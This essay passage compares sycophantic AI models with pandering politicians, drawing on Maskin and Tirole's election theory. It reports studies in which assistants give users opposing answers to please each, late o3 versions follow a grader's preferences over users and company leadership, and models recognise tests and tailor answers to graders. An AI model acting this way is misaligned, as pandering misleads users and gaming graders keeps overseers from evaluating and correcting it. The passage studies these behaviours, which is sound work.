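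Lessons about protecting minorities also apply less when a model can give different people different answers. A town either diverts its lorries or doesn't, so some residents lose either way. But a college chatbot can tell a low-income student about grants and give a wealthier one tips on essays. It can do this only if it knows enough about each student and its training hasn't removed the answers that only a few raters liked. The lessons still apply when an answer affects people other than the user, as when a doctor asks for a report supporting the discharge of a patient who may be seriously ill.

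Pandering by a model is harder to expose because its conversations are private. Cheng and Reshidi give an example of two conversations about intermittent fasting. One user thinks the evidence for it is strong, and the assistant agrees that the evidence is encouraging. The other suspects it is a fad, and the assistant says she is right to be sceptical. Each answer mentions some evidence, so neither user has an obvious reason to object, and neither sees what the other was told.

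A politician who gave two audiences such different accounts would risk a rival or a newspaper comparing the accounts. Some politicians take that risk, as senators did in their letters about immigration. Nobody routinely compares users' private conversations with a model, so lessons that rely on opponents and the press to inform the public apply less well to models.

Competition may even have the opposite effect. A challenger in an election can gain votes by revealing that the incumbent misled people. A rival AI company usually can't see what another company's model told a user, and may win her over more easily with a model that agrees with her. In Cheng and Lee's experiments, people were more willing to return to the model that had endorsed them. Unless users find out that they got bad advice, they may leave the more candid company for one whose model agrees with them.

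### Who chooses the judges

An official can claim a mandate because voters elected her and can vote her out. A model has no such mandate. Its developer chooses the raters, sets the reward and decides when to replace the model. Users can cancel their subscriptions, but they don't get to decide whether the model is replaced.

The officials who most resemble AI models are those who answer to supervisors, and Maskin and Tirole leave them out. They note that most appointed officials are in this position, but they study elections, which are easier to analyse because they don't require a theory of what supervisors want and believe. An account of AI models needs such a theory for developers, because a developer may want its users to be well informed, but it also wants them to come back.

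In an election, voters both judge the official and live under her decisions. In training, one party can judge the model while others live with its behavior. In Højmark and colleagues' experiments, where the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leadership, late versions of o3 often followed the grader's preferences over those of either group. This strengthens the warning about pandering, because a model may please one party at the expense of another that has no say in its training. The House Republicans who impeached Clinton similarly satisfied party activists against the wishes of most Americans, but they still had to face an electorate.

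The developer's control over the model also weakens the case for insulating models from users' approval. A judge who is insulated from voters still has to apply laws that elected legislators wrote, but a developer that stops following users' ratings gives itself more power.

### Who knows more

In Maskin and Tirole's model, the official always knows which action is right. Voters find it harder to know when the question is technical and easier when it is familiar. Maskin and Tirole count questions that are largely about basic values as familiar.

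A congruent official who panders does more harm when voters know less. If the popular action is right 95% of the time, she makes five avoidable mistakes in every 100 decisions. If it is right only 55% of the time, she makes 45.

A model's advantage in knowledge over a rater can be much larger than a legislator's over her constituents, who could read the same budget forecasts if they took the time. A rater who hasn't studied graduate mathematics can't learn it in the few minutes he has to check an answer. On such questions, the lesson that people shouldn't control decisions they can't evaluate applies more strongly to models than to officials.

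A user can also know more than the model. A legislator can hold meetings in her district and ask people about their lives, whereas a model may know only what a user has typed. Suppose a woman asks whether to leave her job. She knows her manager, her savings and how the work affects her health. If her judgement is right 75% of the time and the model's is right 60% of the time, the usual argument for a trustee, that the better-informed party should decide, favours deferring to her. The same conversation may include a question about severance pay, on which the model knows far more and should correct her if she is wrong.

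Greater knowledge doesn't protect an AI model from pandering in the way it protects an official. In Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts's theory, an official who is nearly certain of the right policy won't pander because she would lose too much by choosing the wrong one. The AI assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested could correctly name the poets who wrote certain poems, but still frequently went along with users who misattributed them. In Shapira and colleagues' theory, knowledge helps a model for a different reason. If the model rarely agrees with a false claim, training has few agreeable answers to amplify.

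### Testing a model and changing its incentives

Canes-Wrone and Shotts had to learn how presidents behave near an election from only six re-election campaigns. Botas and colleagues collected about 201,000 answers to their 11,172 messages. Their test didn't require access to the models' inner workings, so outsiders can run it on models that companies sell but don't publish.

Researchers can also check the measurement method in ways that have no equivalent in the study of officials. Botas and colleagues had their judges estimate how much confidence an answer expressed in a claim and, separately, in the claim's opposite. The two estimates should add up to 1, and on average the sum was off by only 0.03.

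One pessimistic lesson from politics is that voters can't reward an official for following her private information, because they don't know what it is. A developer can get around this problem with a model by comparing its answer with the one it gives when the question is neutral, and lowering its score if the answers differ only because of the user's opinion.

Developers can also commit to incentives that voters can't. Maskin and Tirole describe a constitution that would stop pandering by giving an official only a limited chance of re-election after a popular choice, but they doubt that voters could stick to a random rule. A developer can write its rule into the reward, such as Shapira and colleagues' penalty for agreement. But the company has to be willing to use the penalty, and it may not be if users enjoy the answers the penalty would discourage.

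A model is harder to test if it recognises the test. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which a model chose what users wanted because it reasoned that graders would reward this. In another case, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between its grader and its user as a test and wrote code in the user's preferred style. This is one reason the researchers used training documents to change what models believed, instead of stating the grader's preferences in a prompt.

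Developers can sometimes check a model's internal activity for signs that it is aware of being graded, while voters have no comparable way to find out whether a legislator was thinking about the polls. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic used such a method on Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of awareness of a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.
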